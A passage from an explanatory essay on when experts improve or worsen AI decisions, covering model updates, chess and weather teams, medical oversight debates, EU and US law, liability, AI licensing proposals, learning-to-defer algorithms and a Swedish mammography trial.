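| Old | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80% | 97% |
| New | 700 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 90% | 87% |

Although the AI has improved by 10 points, the team has got worse by the same amount. The radiologist now accepts 100 wrong answers she has no reason to suspect and replaces right answers on 30 of the implant scans.

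In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019), online workers decided case by case whether to accept an AI's recommendation and learned from feedback which kinds of case it got wrong. When the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one that made errors on new kinds of case, the teams performed worse. An update that kept the old system's strengths did not cause this drop.

They measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the radiology example, this is 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. Using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, they showed that ordinary retraining on more data can introduce many new errors. Developers can reduce these errors by adding a training penalty when the new version fails on a case the old one got right, often with little loss of accuracy. A regulator that checks only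 total accuracy would approve the update in the table.

The participants were not specialists, and the AI's mistakes followed a pattern that people could learn in a short session. Real systems fail in less obvious ways, so an expert may have less knowledge that an update could make outdated. But an endoscopist or radiologist who has spent two years learning how a system behaves may take longer to stop relying on that knowledge than someone who learned it that afternoon.

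Language models can change abruptly between versions with the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 to tell prime numbers from composite ones. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. In *MUSCLE*, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) found that when developers replaced one open model with a better one, the new model got some questions wrong that the older one had answered correctly. They reduced these errors by training a small add-on to preserve the older model's right answers.

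These studies tested models alone. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, comes closer to measuring the effect on users. They collected about 19,000 examples of how people who saw a model answer one question changed their guess about whether it would get another one right. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People who see a model answer hard questions well come to trust it on easy ones, where it sometimes fails. This suggests that experts may misjudge a better model even without habits learned from an older one, but this prediction still needs to be tested by following specialists through an actual update.

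### Chess teams

Even an expert who keeps every skill can become less useful as the AI improves, as the break-even calculation implies. Chess has the longest public history of this change. In 1998, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer during the games. They drew 3–3. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

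In a 2005 online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers, human–computer teams beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the way the amateurs worked with their machines. They were good at getting the programs to examine the right positions, which doesn't require playing chess at the highest level.

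Writers often claim that chess engines alone had overtaken human–computer teams by 2017, but they usually don't cite a match. The most famous result of that year, AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws against the engine Stockfish, involved no human players. In 2014, Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that human–computer teams had won 53 games at a tournament that year and engines alone had won 42. Such totals don't establish which is stronger, because they depend on how many of each took part and who had the faster computers.

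A fair test would give both sides the same engine and hardware and add a person to only one. It would need many games, because strong engines usually draw with each other. If 95% of games were draws and the person raised the team's score from 50% to 51%, it would take about 480 games just to reduce the margin of error to one point.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and the international federation permits engines. Almost every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. This is good evidence that people now add very little to a strong engine, but not that they make it worse or that the change happened in 2017.

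### Weather forecasters

Weather services have better records because they score their forecasts every day. Forecasters start from a computer model's output and change it where they think it is wrong, so researchers can compare the forecast before and after the human edits.

David Novak and colleagues (2014) compared forecasters at the American government's national forecasting centre with computer models in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. Over two decades, the forecasters improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40% when predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. They improved on the more accurate European model by only 5% to 15%, and they did not beat the best automatic method, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases.

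The forecasters' improvement over one standard set of automatic temperature forecasts was growing over those years, and their skill had not collapsed. Whether they seemed to add a lot of value or none depended on which automatic forecast the researchers compared them with. A service deciding whether to keep the human step needs to compare them with the best one. Machine-learning models have since overtaken the European model on many measures, so the best automatic forecast is probably harder for forecasters to beat now.

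The forecasters' contribution was also uneven. They generally improved temperature forecasts a great deal when they changed the automatic figure by 8°F or more. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics*, Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass (2005) found a similar pattern at 29 American sites. A simple average of automatic forecasts matched or beat the human forecasters at nearly all of them, but the humans kept an advantage in the first 12 hours and in some unusual weather. Forecasters can see radar images and measurements that arrived after the model began its run, whereas a chess player and an engine both see the whole board.

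## What reasons are given for keeping an expert in the loop, and how strong are they?

Weather forecasters can defend their role by showing that their edits make forecasts more accurate. People who want a physician or judge to approve an AI's decisions often claim the same benefit, but they also give reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as the need for someone to answer to the patient when treatment goes wrong. Trials can refute the claim that experts improve decisions. They can also show whether the person who answers for a decision had any real control over it, but not who ought to answer for it.

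### Reasons that depend on better decisions

The most common reason is that an expert will catch the AI's errors. A hospital can test this by checking whether its physicians' overrides are right more often than wrong. In Campagner and colleagues' seven datasets, overrides failed this test whenever the AI was more accurate than the clinicians.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform physicians who have access to the same AI. This contradicts the fundamental theorem of informatics as the article states it, that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. Charles Friedman, who proposed the theorem in 2009, made the weaker claim that a person with an information resource does better than the same person without it, which is augmentation rather than synergy. Most trials still support Friedman's version, but it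 gives no reason to keep the person when the computer could work alone.

Supporters of oversight also expect experts to do better on unusual cases, because a specialist can reason from how a disease works when there are few past examples. But rarity alone doesn't guarantee this advantage. In Microsoft's diagnostic test, which used cases unusual enough for a journal to publish, the AI beat generalist physicians by a wide margin. A trial in which the AI matched specialists on rare or atypical patients would weaken this argument, as would evidence that specialists can't tell which patients need them.

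Experts may also know facts that the record leaves out, as in Meehl's broken-leg case. This reason is weaker if the AI does just as well once someone gives it the missing facts, or if experts who have those facts decide no better. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study had such facts and still did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Systems that question patients, such as Google's AMIE, can also collect facts that only the doctor used to hear.

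### Reasons that would survive a more accurate AI

Adam Rodman helped run the study in which OpenAI's o1 outscored two physicians at emergency triage, but he still wants physicians to be accountable for treatment. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), he and a colleague, Parsons, argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome remain a physician's duties however accurate AI becomes.

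This argument from accountability holds only if the physician can affect the result. Someone who approves hundreds of AI readings in a shift signs each one but has little chance to prevent a mistake. A hospital or manufacturer can also pay compensation and correct a fault, although it can't explain a choice it made to the patient in person.

Contestability means a person can challenge a decision and get someone to reconsider it. It matters most when an institution refuses something, such as bail or insurance cover. A human reviewer can provide contestability by hearing appeals, without signing off on every decision beforehand, and a reviewer who does sign off on every decision may provide very little of it. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that the American insurer's doctors had used an automated system to deny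 more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

A correct prediction doesn't determine the right treatment, because that also depends on the patient's values. Surgery for prostate cancer may lower a man's risk of dying from it but leave him incontinent, and he has to decide how much each matters to him. Rajiva Gupta, a physician, writes in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that automating diagnosis doesn't settle whether a treatment is affordable or wanted. But doctors aren't reliable judges of what patients want either. *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (Mulley et al., 2012) cites research in which doctors believed that keeping the breast was a top priority for 71% of breast cancer patients, but only 7% of patients said it was. There is therefore a strong case for asking patients what they want, but a weaker one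 for assuming that a physician must ask them.

Patients' trust depends on what they believe about oversight. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a human conducted a final review. If they believe the review makes them safer but it actually introduces errors, their trust is based on a false belief. Their views could change once they learn how the systems perform with and without review.

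Hospitals also need people who can work when the computers fail. In May 2024, a ransomware attack cut the American hospital chain Ascension off from its electronic records for about a month. But approving an AI's answers does little to prepare doctors to work without it, as Bainbridge's operators showed. A hospital worried about outages would do better to have its doctors regularly handle some cases without AI.

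| Reason | Evidence that would count against it | Role it supports for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Overrides are wrong more often than right | Checking every decision |
| Unusual cases | The AI does as well on them, or experts can't recognise them | Taking over those cases |
| Facts outside the record | The AI does as well with the same facts, or experts use them badly | Supplying the facts, or deciding those cases |
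| Accountability | Harmed patients get explanations and redress just as reliably from an organisation | Controlling the decision they answer for |
| Contestability | Human reviewers rarely correct wrong decisions | Hearing appeals |
| Patients' values | Patients choose treatments that suit their goals just as well with an AI | Helping patients choose |
| Trust | Patients stop wanting human review once they know its effects | Whatever role informed patients want |
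| Physical care | Machines perform the procedures as safely | Operating, examining and delivering babies |
| Working without the system | Backup systems cover outages, or supervision doesn't preserve skill | Regular unaided practice |

Catching errors is the only reason in the table that clearly requires an expert to look at every decision. It is also the reason that weakens most as the AI becomes more accurate.

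### The argument for leaving the physician out

The most prominent attack on keeping an expert in the loop appeared in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, and the technology executives Neal and Vinod Khosla argue that, for cognitive work, AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians working with or without AI.

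Some argue that a physician who stays in the loop to correct AI will probably make its performance worse. They hold that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who rely on it lose skill. They also cite evidence that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together.

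Their evidence comes from studies published since January 2024, including the AMIE and Microsoft comparisons, along with some earlier work on human–AI teams. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists other results they use. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Internal-medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice assistant reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That trial involved real patients, but only 32, and the assistant applied dosing rules that clinicians had chosen.

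Emanuel told Ron Southwick in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. A break-even calculation supports him. Such an AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases. A physician who corrects 5 of them reduces the total number of errors only if they wrongly change fewer than 5 of the 9,990 right answers, or about one in 2,000.

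But the diagnostic systems in these studies are far less than 99.9% accurate. In its 2025 test on difficult published cases, Microsoft's system was right about 80% of the time. At that level, a physician who corrected half its errors would still improve overall accuracy, as long as they changed fewer than one in eight of its right answers to wrong ones. Emanuel's example assumes a nearly perfect AI, so its relevance depends largely on how soon one is built.

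Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters and that language models still behave unpredictably in some adversarial tests. They also cite a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including in diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and cases with atypical features. They note that surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people. Even so, they expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

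epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they make an exception for radiology, where they think human–AI collaboration works best because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. This fits their general rule, since the team should do better when the human is not the weaker member. But the exception could disappear with a better AI, and in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, the AI already outperformed most of the radiologists.

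epocrates also reports that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies showing no clear AI advantage, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable for judging what AI can do now, since an old model's failure says little about its successors. The essay does not apply the same standard to teams. Its main evidence there is Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis, in which most of the experiments used even older systems. Vaccaro and colleagues later found a similar pattern with generative AI, so the conclusion may still hold, but the essay's own test for excluding old studies would exclude much of its case.

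Two of the four contributors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Curai currently keeps physicians for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, so it sells the kind of hybrid care the essay expects AI to surpass. Vinod Khosla mentions the investment in a follow-up, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, which argues against giving doctors the final say in every case. These interests are a good reason to look closely at which studies the essay leaves out, though they don't refute its argument.

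### Which premises survive the replies

Physicians reacted angrily to the essay, but some of its critics accept parts of its argument. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, wrote that AI could certainly come to make some medical decisions better than most doctors, and that he would be surprised if anyone disagreed. Southwick reported that Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, objected that the studies were not based on real-world medicine and that the claim "remains unproven".

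John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), raised the same problem. TecnoAndroid reports that he criticised many of the studies as unblinded simulations and pointed out that some don't support Emanuel's thesis. He also cited a University of Oxford study in which people struggled to use language models to assess medical problems. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that his prediction covered the next four. This is a fair defence of his forecast, but it doesn't support his claim about present performance.

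The Oxford study, led by Andrew Bean, gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. If patients leave out important symptoms, an AI's high score on complete case descriptions is weak evidence of how well it will do when they consult it directly.

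Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), a post on the site of Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. They argue that the participants were describing someone else's illness, and that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so, whereas a participant might tell the AI only that it was bad. They also cite AMIE's success at taking histories, but the patients in the AMIE study were actors with invented illnesses, so it can't show how real patients describe their symptoms either. The study does show that a system built to ask good questions can get more information from a conversation than a general chatbot that relies on the user to volunteer it.

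Their best evidence is a 2025 study by Dan Zeltzer and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which covered 461 online urgent-care visits. An AI questioned real patients by text and suggested treatment, then a physician saw the patient and made the final recommendation. Expert reviewers rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians'. They rated the two equally good in about 68% of visits, the AI better in 21% and the physician better in 11%.

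The evidence for the essay's claim comes from a working clinic, not invented cases. The physicians had access to the AI's suggestions, but it is unclear how many read them before deciding. The reviewers judged the recommendations rather than what happened to the patients, and K Health, the company behind the AI, funded the study.

The premise about a widening gap is fairly secure because AI systems are improving quickly, which could widen the gap even if physicians lost no skill. The essay's argument therefore depends less on deskilling than its wording suggests, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on deskilling. The comparison with chess adds little because the evidence that engines overtook human–computer teams in 2017 is weak.

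The premise about teams holds on average, but the essay treats it too much like a law. In the 52 clinical studies it cites, clinicians with AI did about seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to Gupta's article in the Hindustan Times. Some teams, though fewer than half, beat both of their members. The essay also applies its conclusion to people "on the loop", but Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence about them because nearly all gave a person the final decision.

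Better performance on the five tasks may also not improve patients' health. Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, compares the essay's evidence with decades of attempts to improve hospitals by measuring how they deliver care. Some of those measures became popular despite weak evidence that they helped patients. *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (Wachter and colleagues, 2008) describes one example. American hospitals had to report how often they gave pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours, which encouraged doctors to give the drugs to people who turned out not to have pneumonia.

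Ranji also cites the Kenyan trial, in which better notes did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. That trial had no AI-only group, so it isn't evidence for or against using AI alone. His warning also applies to supervised care, since nobody has yet shown that having a physician approve a strong AI's decisions improves patients' outcomes.

Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already assembled the facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He objects that the essay neglects what else physicians do, such as explaining a grave prognosis or steering someone towards the right choice. He compares doctors to doormen, who take in parcels and listen to complaints as well as opening doors. Expensive buildings still employ doormen, even though automatic doors seemed to make them unnecessary.

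Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply to Wachter's doorman analogy that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million American cases a year. They compare keeping physicians in the loop with letting people drive when a self-driving car would be safer. That comparison isn't apt, because autonomous medical AI hasn't been proven on real patients as thoroughly as the cars have on real roads. But Wachter's analogy doesn't justify having physicians routinely approve the AI's output either. A doorman can keep his job without operating the automatic door, and a physician could explain a diagnosis and help the patient choose a treatment without having the power to change the diagnosis.

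The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) also offers no evidence that patients do better when a physician approves each AI decision. It lists five enduring responsibilities for physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology and training future physicians. It accepts that physicians need not keep every task they perform now, but says they remain responsible for weighing risks and patients' goals.

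In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte said physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, and chest pain often requires physical care as well as a diagnosis. But patients' current reluctance doesn't show whether a physician's approval would make the model's diagnosis more accurate.

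### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act generally requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and tools for courts. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the article, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it, and they should remain aware of automation bias.

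Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological weakness that could defeat it, the tendency to over-rely on AI output. But awareness of that tendency is a weak remedy. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had trained in evaluating AI critically, and errors planted in the AI's output still lowered their scores. Article 14 also doesn't explicitly require a provider to show that the overseer and the AI together make fewer errors than the AI alone.

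Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that organisations using high-risk systems also have duties under Article 26. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those logs could help an auditor learn whether overrides do more good than harm, provided the hospital also records the physicians' own judgments.

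The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses, such as those in courts and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises, with tighter limits on the use of health data. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

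An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" without thinking. European data-protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could count as an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. An AI's answer could raise a similar question if a doctor routinely accepts it.

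The United States has no general equivalent, but states have passed narrower rules. KFF reports that in 2026, eight states restricted health insurers from relying solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage. At least five restricted AI in mental health care, and California required health facilities to protect clinicians' independent judgment when they use clinical AI. The insurance laws serve contestability and accountability more directly than accuracy, because they protect people from being refused coverage by AI alone, even if a human would not always decide better.

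### Who pays when the advice is wrong

In American malpractice law, a physician's liability usually depends on whether they provided the standard of care, meaning what a competent physician would have done in the same situation. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this test to physicians who receive advice from AI. A table in the paper assumes that a physician who rejects unusual advice gives standard care instead, and that one who rejects standard advice gives unusual care.

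| AI's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for this patient | Good result | Harm, and probably liability |
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Harm, but probably no liability | Good result |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | Good result | Harm, but probably no liability |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Harm, and probably liability | Good result |

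A physician can therefore avoid most legal risk by giving standard care whatever the AI advises. This discourages reckless use of AI, but it also discourages physicians from following the AI when it correctly recommends something different for a patient. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues advised physicians to learn when an algorithm applies and how much to trust it. The incentives would change if following AI became part of the standard of care, which Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes as possible.

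Jurors may already expect physicians to heed a correct warning. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, about 73% when an AI had spotted the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who fears such a verdict has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when they seem wrong.

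*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Following the AI could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit for delay if the lump proves cancerous. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time.

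The AMA wants to redistribute that responsibility. Its October 2026 liability brief, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), assigns it according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for design, health systems for how they deploy AI, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. In November, the AMA also resolved to seek laws protecting physicians who reject AI advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

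The two positions conflict when harm results because a physician rejected correct AI advice that they had good reason to accept and were able to follow. Under the brief's principle, the physician should bear some responsibility for the harm, but a law that broadly protects physicians who reject AI advice would remove that responsibility. It would protect physicians who make good overrides, but also those who make the bad ones that already eliminate many teams' advantage.

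The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable for defective AI. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured patient can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The patient must still show that the AI was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts may presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. National law still governs a physician's negligence separately.

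### Oversight that protects the system

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named the problem of misplaced blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and its makers, even when the operator had little control.

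A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates the danger. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and investigators identified her inattention as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had poor safety procedures and did too little to keep its drivers alert, and that its software failed to classify Herzberg correctly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

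Vasquez was at fault, but her employer had relied on her for the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge's research showed people do badly. A radiologist who checks thousands of correct AI results before seeing a wrong one has a similar task, even with no phone to distract them.

Ben Green (2022) extends the criticism to governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to a human reviewer.

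Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. Green's evidence that people make poor overseers is stronger than his evidence that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad systems, which is harder to measure. Some people do oversee algorithms well, such as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County who departed from faulty scores without knowing about the fault. Green's test would allow that kind of oversight, since an agency could show that it worked.

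### Licensing the AI instead

If a human reviewer can't guarantee safety, a regulator could test the AI itself and decide what it may do alone. In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel agreed on this approach, although three months later they publicly disagreed about how much of medicine such systems should take over.

Some American lawmakers and officials are moving in this direction. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, according to a resolution before an AMA section. The resolution also discusses Utah's pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. Under the state's plan, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that considered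 evaluating generative AI devices similarly to how physicians are evaluated, Axios reported.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a much more permissive model bill for state legislatures. As Nonalgorithmic describes the bill, a company could obtain a provisional two-year licence for an AI that diagnoses, treats and prescribes without human supervision of each case. If the state failed to decide within 90 days, the company would receive the licence automatically on the basis of its own sworn statement. Material limits on what the AI could do would need two-thirds support from an advisory board chosen by the governor. Idaho and Iowa lawmakers introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one.

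The bill requires a company to name a physician as medical director but does not make the physician liable for the AI's outputs merely for holding that role, which avoids creating a moral crumple zone. The bill also caps some damages for companies in a regulatory trial scheme, so a harmed patient could have no physician to hold responsible and only a limited claim against the company. Nonalgorithmic raises the objection that a board can question and discipline a licensed physician, whereas the bill would license a company while software made the decisions.

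The AMA has moved closer to accepting autonomy than Whyte's remarks in August suggested. In June, it had adopted policies that described AI as an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker. Under its October framework for AI that takes on clinical functions, clinical authority should be "earned through evidence" and oversight can change as performance does. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework covers what function the AI performs, what evidence supports it, what it may do under which conditions, and who is responsible. The AMA would authorise a system for a defined function, while the Cicero bill would license the company behind it as a health care provider.

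The standard for granting a licence matters as much as who holds it. The Cicero bill would grant a full licence to an AI that performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". An AI could meet that standard by matching an ordinary physician, even if physicians using the same AI did better than either alone.

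## Which ways of dividing the work keep the collaboration useful?

Instead of having a physician approve every AI answer, a hospital can let the AI decide some cases alone and give the rest to physicians. This prevents physicians from overriding correct AI answers, because only one of the two decides each case. But it also prevents them from correcting each other's mistakes, so a perfect team that judged every case together would do better than any division of the work. Real teams rarely come close to that, and a hospital needs to know whether its physicians settle disagreements with the AI well enough to justify asking them about every case.

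### How a deferral algorithm assigns cases

For each case, a deferral algorithm estimates the AI's and the expert's chances of error, then gives the case to whichever has the lower estimate.

| Scan | AI's estimated error | Radiologist's estimated error | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 2% | 5% | AI |
| Breast implant | 25% | 10% | Radiologist |
| Badly blurred image | 30% | 35% | AI |

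Dividing these three scans this way gives an expected error of 14%, compared with 19% if the AI reads them all and about 17% if the radiologist does. A simpler rule, handing over every scan on which the AI is unsure, would send the blurred scan to the radiologist, who is even more likely than the AI to get it wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this idea into something developers can train a system to do. Their system has a classifier, h, which gives an answer, and a rejector, r, which equals 0 when the classifier decides the case and 1 when the expert does. Training aims to minimise:

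L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

x is the information the AI has, y is the right answer and m is the expert's answer. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false, and E is the average over all cases. The formula counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rejector defers to the expert when the expert's chance of being right, given the input x, is at least as high as the probability of the AI's most likely answer. The rule still works when the expert has information the AI lacks, such as the patient's history, because it depends only on how often the expert is right about cases that look like this one to the AI. A hospital can also count the expert's time against deferring. If it treats one reading as equivalent to 20 percentage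 points of error, the radiologist's 10% error rate on the implant scan counts as 30%, and the scan stays with the AI.

Mozannar and Sontag train an AI to diagnose cases and to choose which ones to leave to an expert at the same time, by treating "defer" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. They show that training the AI as usual, then comparing it with a separate estimate of when the expert is right, can waste the AI's abilities on cases the expert will decide anyway. Imagine 600 scans of one kind, which the expert always reads correctly, and 400 of another. A simple AI trained on all of them might get 75% of each kind right. If the expert takes the 600, the pair gets 900 right. If the AI had concentrated on the other 400 and reached 95%, the pair would get 980 right. Mozannar and Sontag expect the benefit to be largest when the AI has little data or capacity. Their chest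 X-ray tests used simulated experts, so the method still had to be tested with real radiologists.

### What makes deferral difficult in practice

A hospital seldom has enough data on each expert. If a radiologist has read 30 scans with implants and got three wrong, her true error rate on such scans could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, so the hospital can't conclude that she is more accurate than an AI that errs on 25% of them. Pooling all the radiologists' answers gives a firmer estimate but hides the differences between them. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) proposes a method for training when experts have labelled only some of the cases.

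An expert's performance can also change once the algorithm starts choosing her cases. The estimates of her performance come from the ordinary mix of scans, but she will now see mostly difficult ones, and more of them will show disease. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, people missed objects less often when those objects appeared more often, so she may miss fewer cancers than the estimates predict and perhaps raise more false alarms. Experts also learn, tire and leave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers changes in which experts are available.

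The algorithm may also refer 300 scans on a day when the radiologists can read only 100. They should get the scans on which they reduce the expected error most, which may not be the ones the AI is most likely to misread. Giving them the implant scan in the table reduces the expected error by 15 percentage points. If the AI has a 40% chance of misreading a scan and the radiologists have a 38% chance, giving it to them reduces the expected error by only two points.

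If the AI becomes at least as accurate as the expert on every kind of case it can recognise, the algorithm will stop handing cases over. Deferral then protects accuracy but leaves the expert with nothing to do.

### The Swedish trial of risk-based reading

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MASAI trial used AI to divide the reading of mammograms. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10 (about 7% of the total). The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to reveal the AI's marks on suspicious areas only at the end of their own reading. Examinations that scored 7 or lower had no marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every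 examination without AI.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

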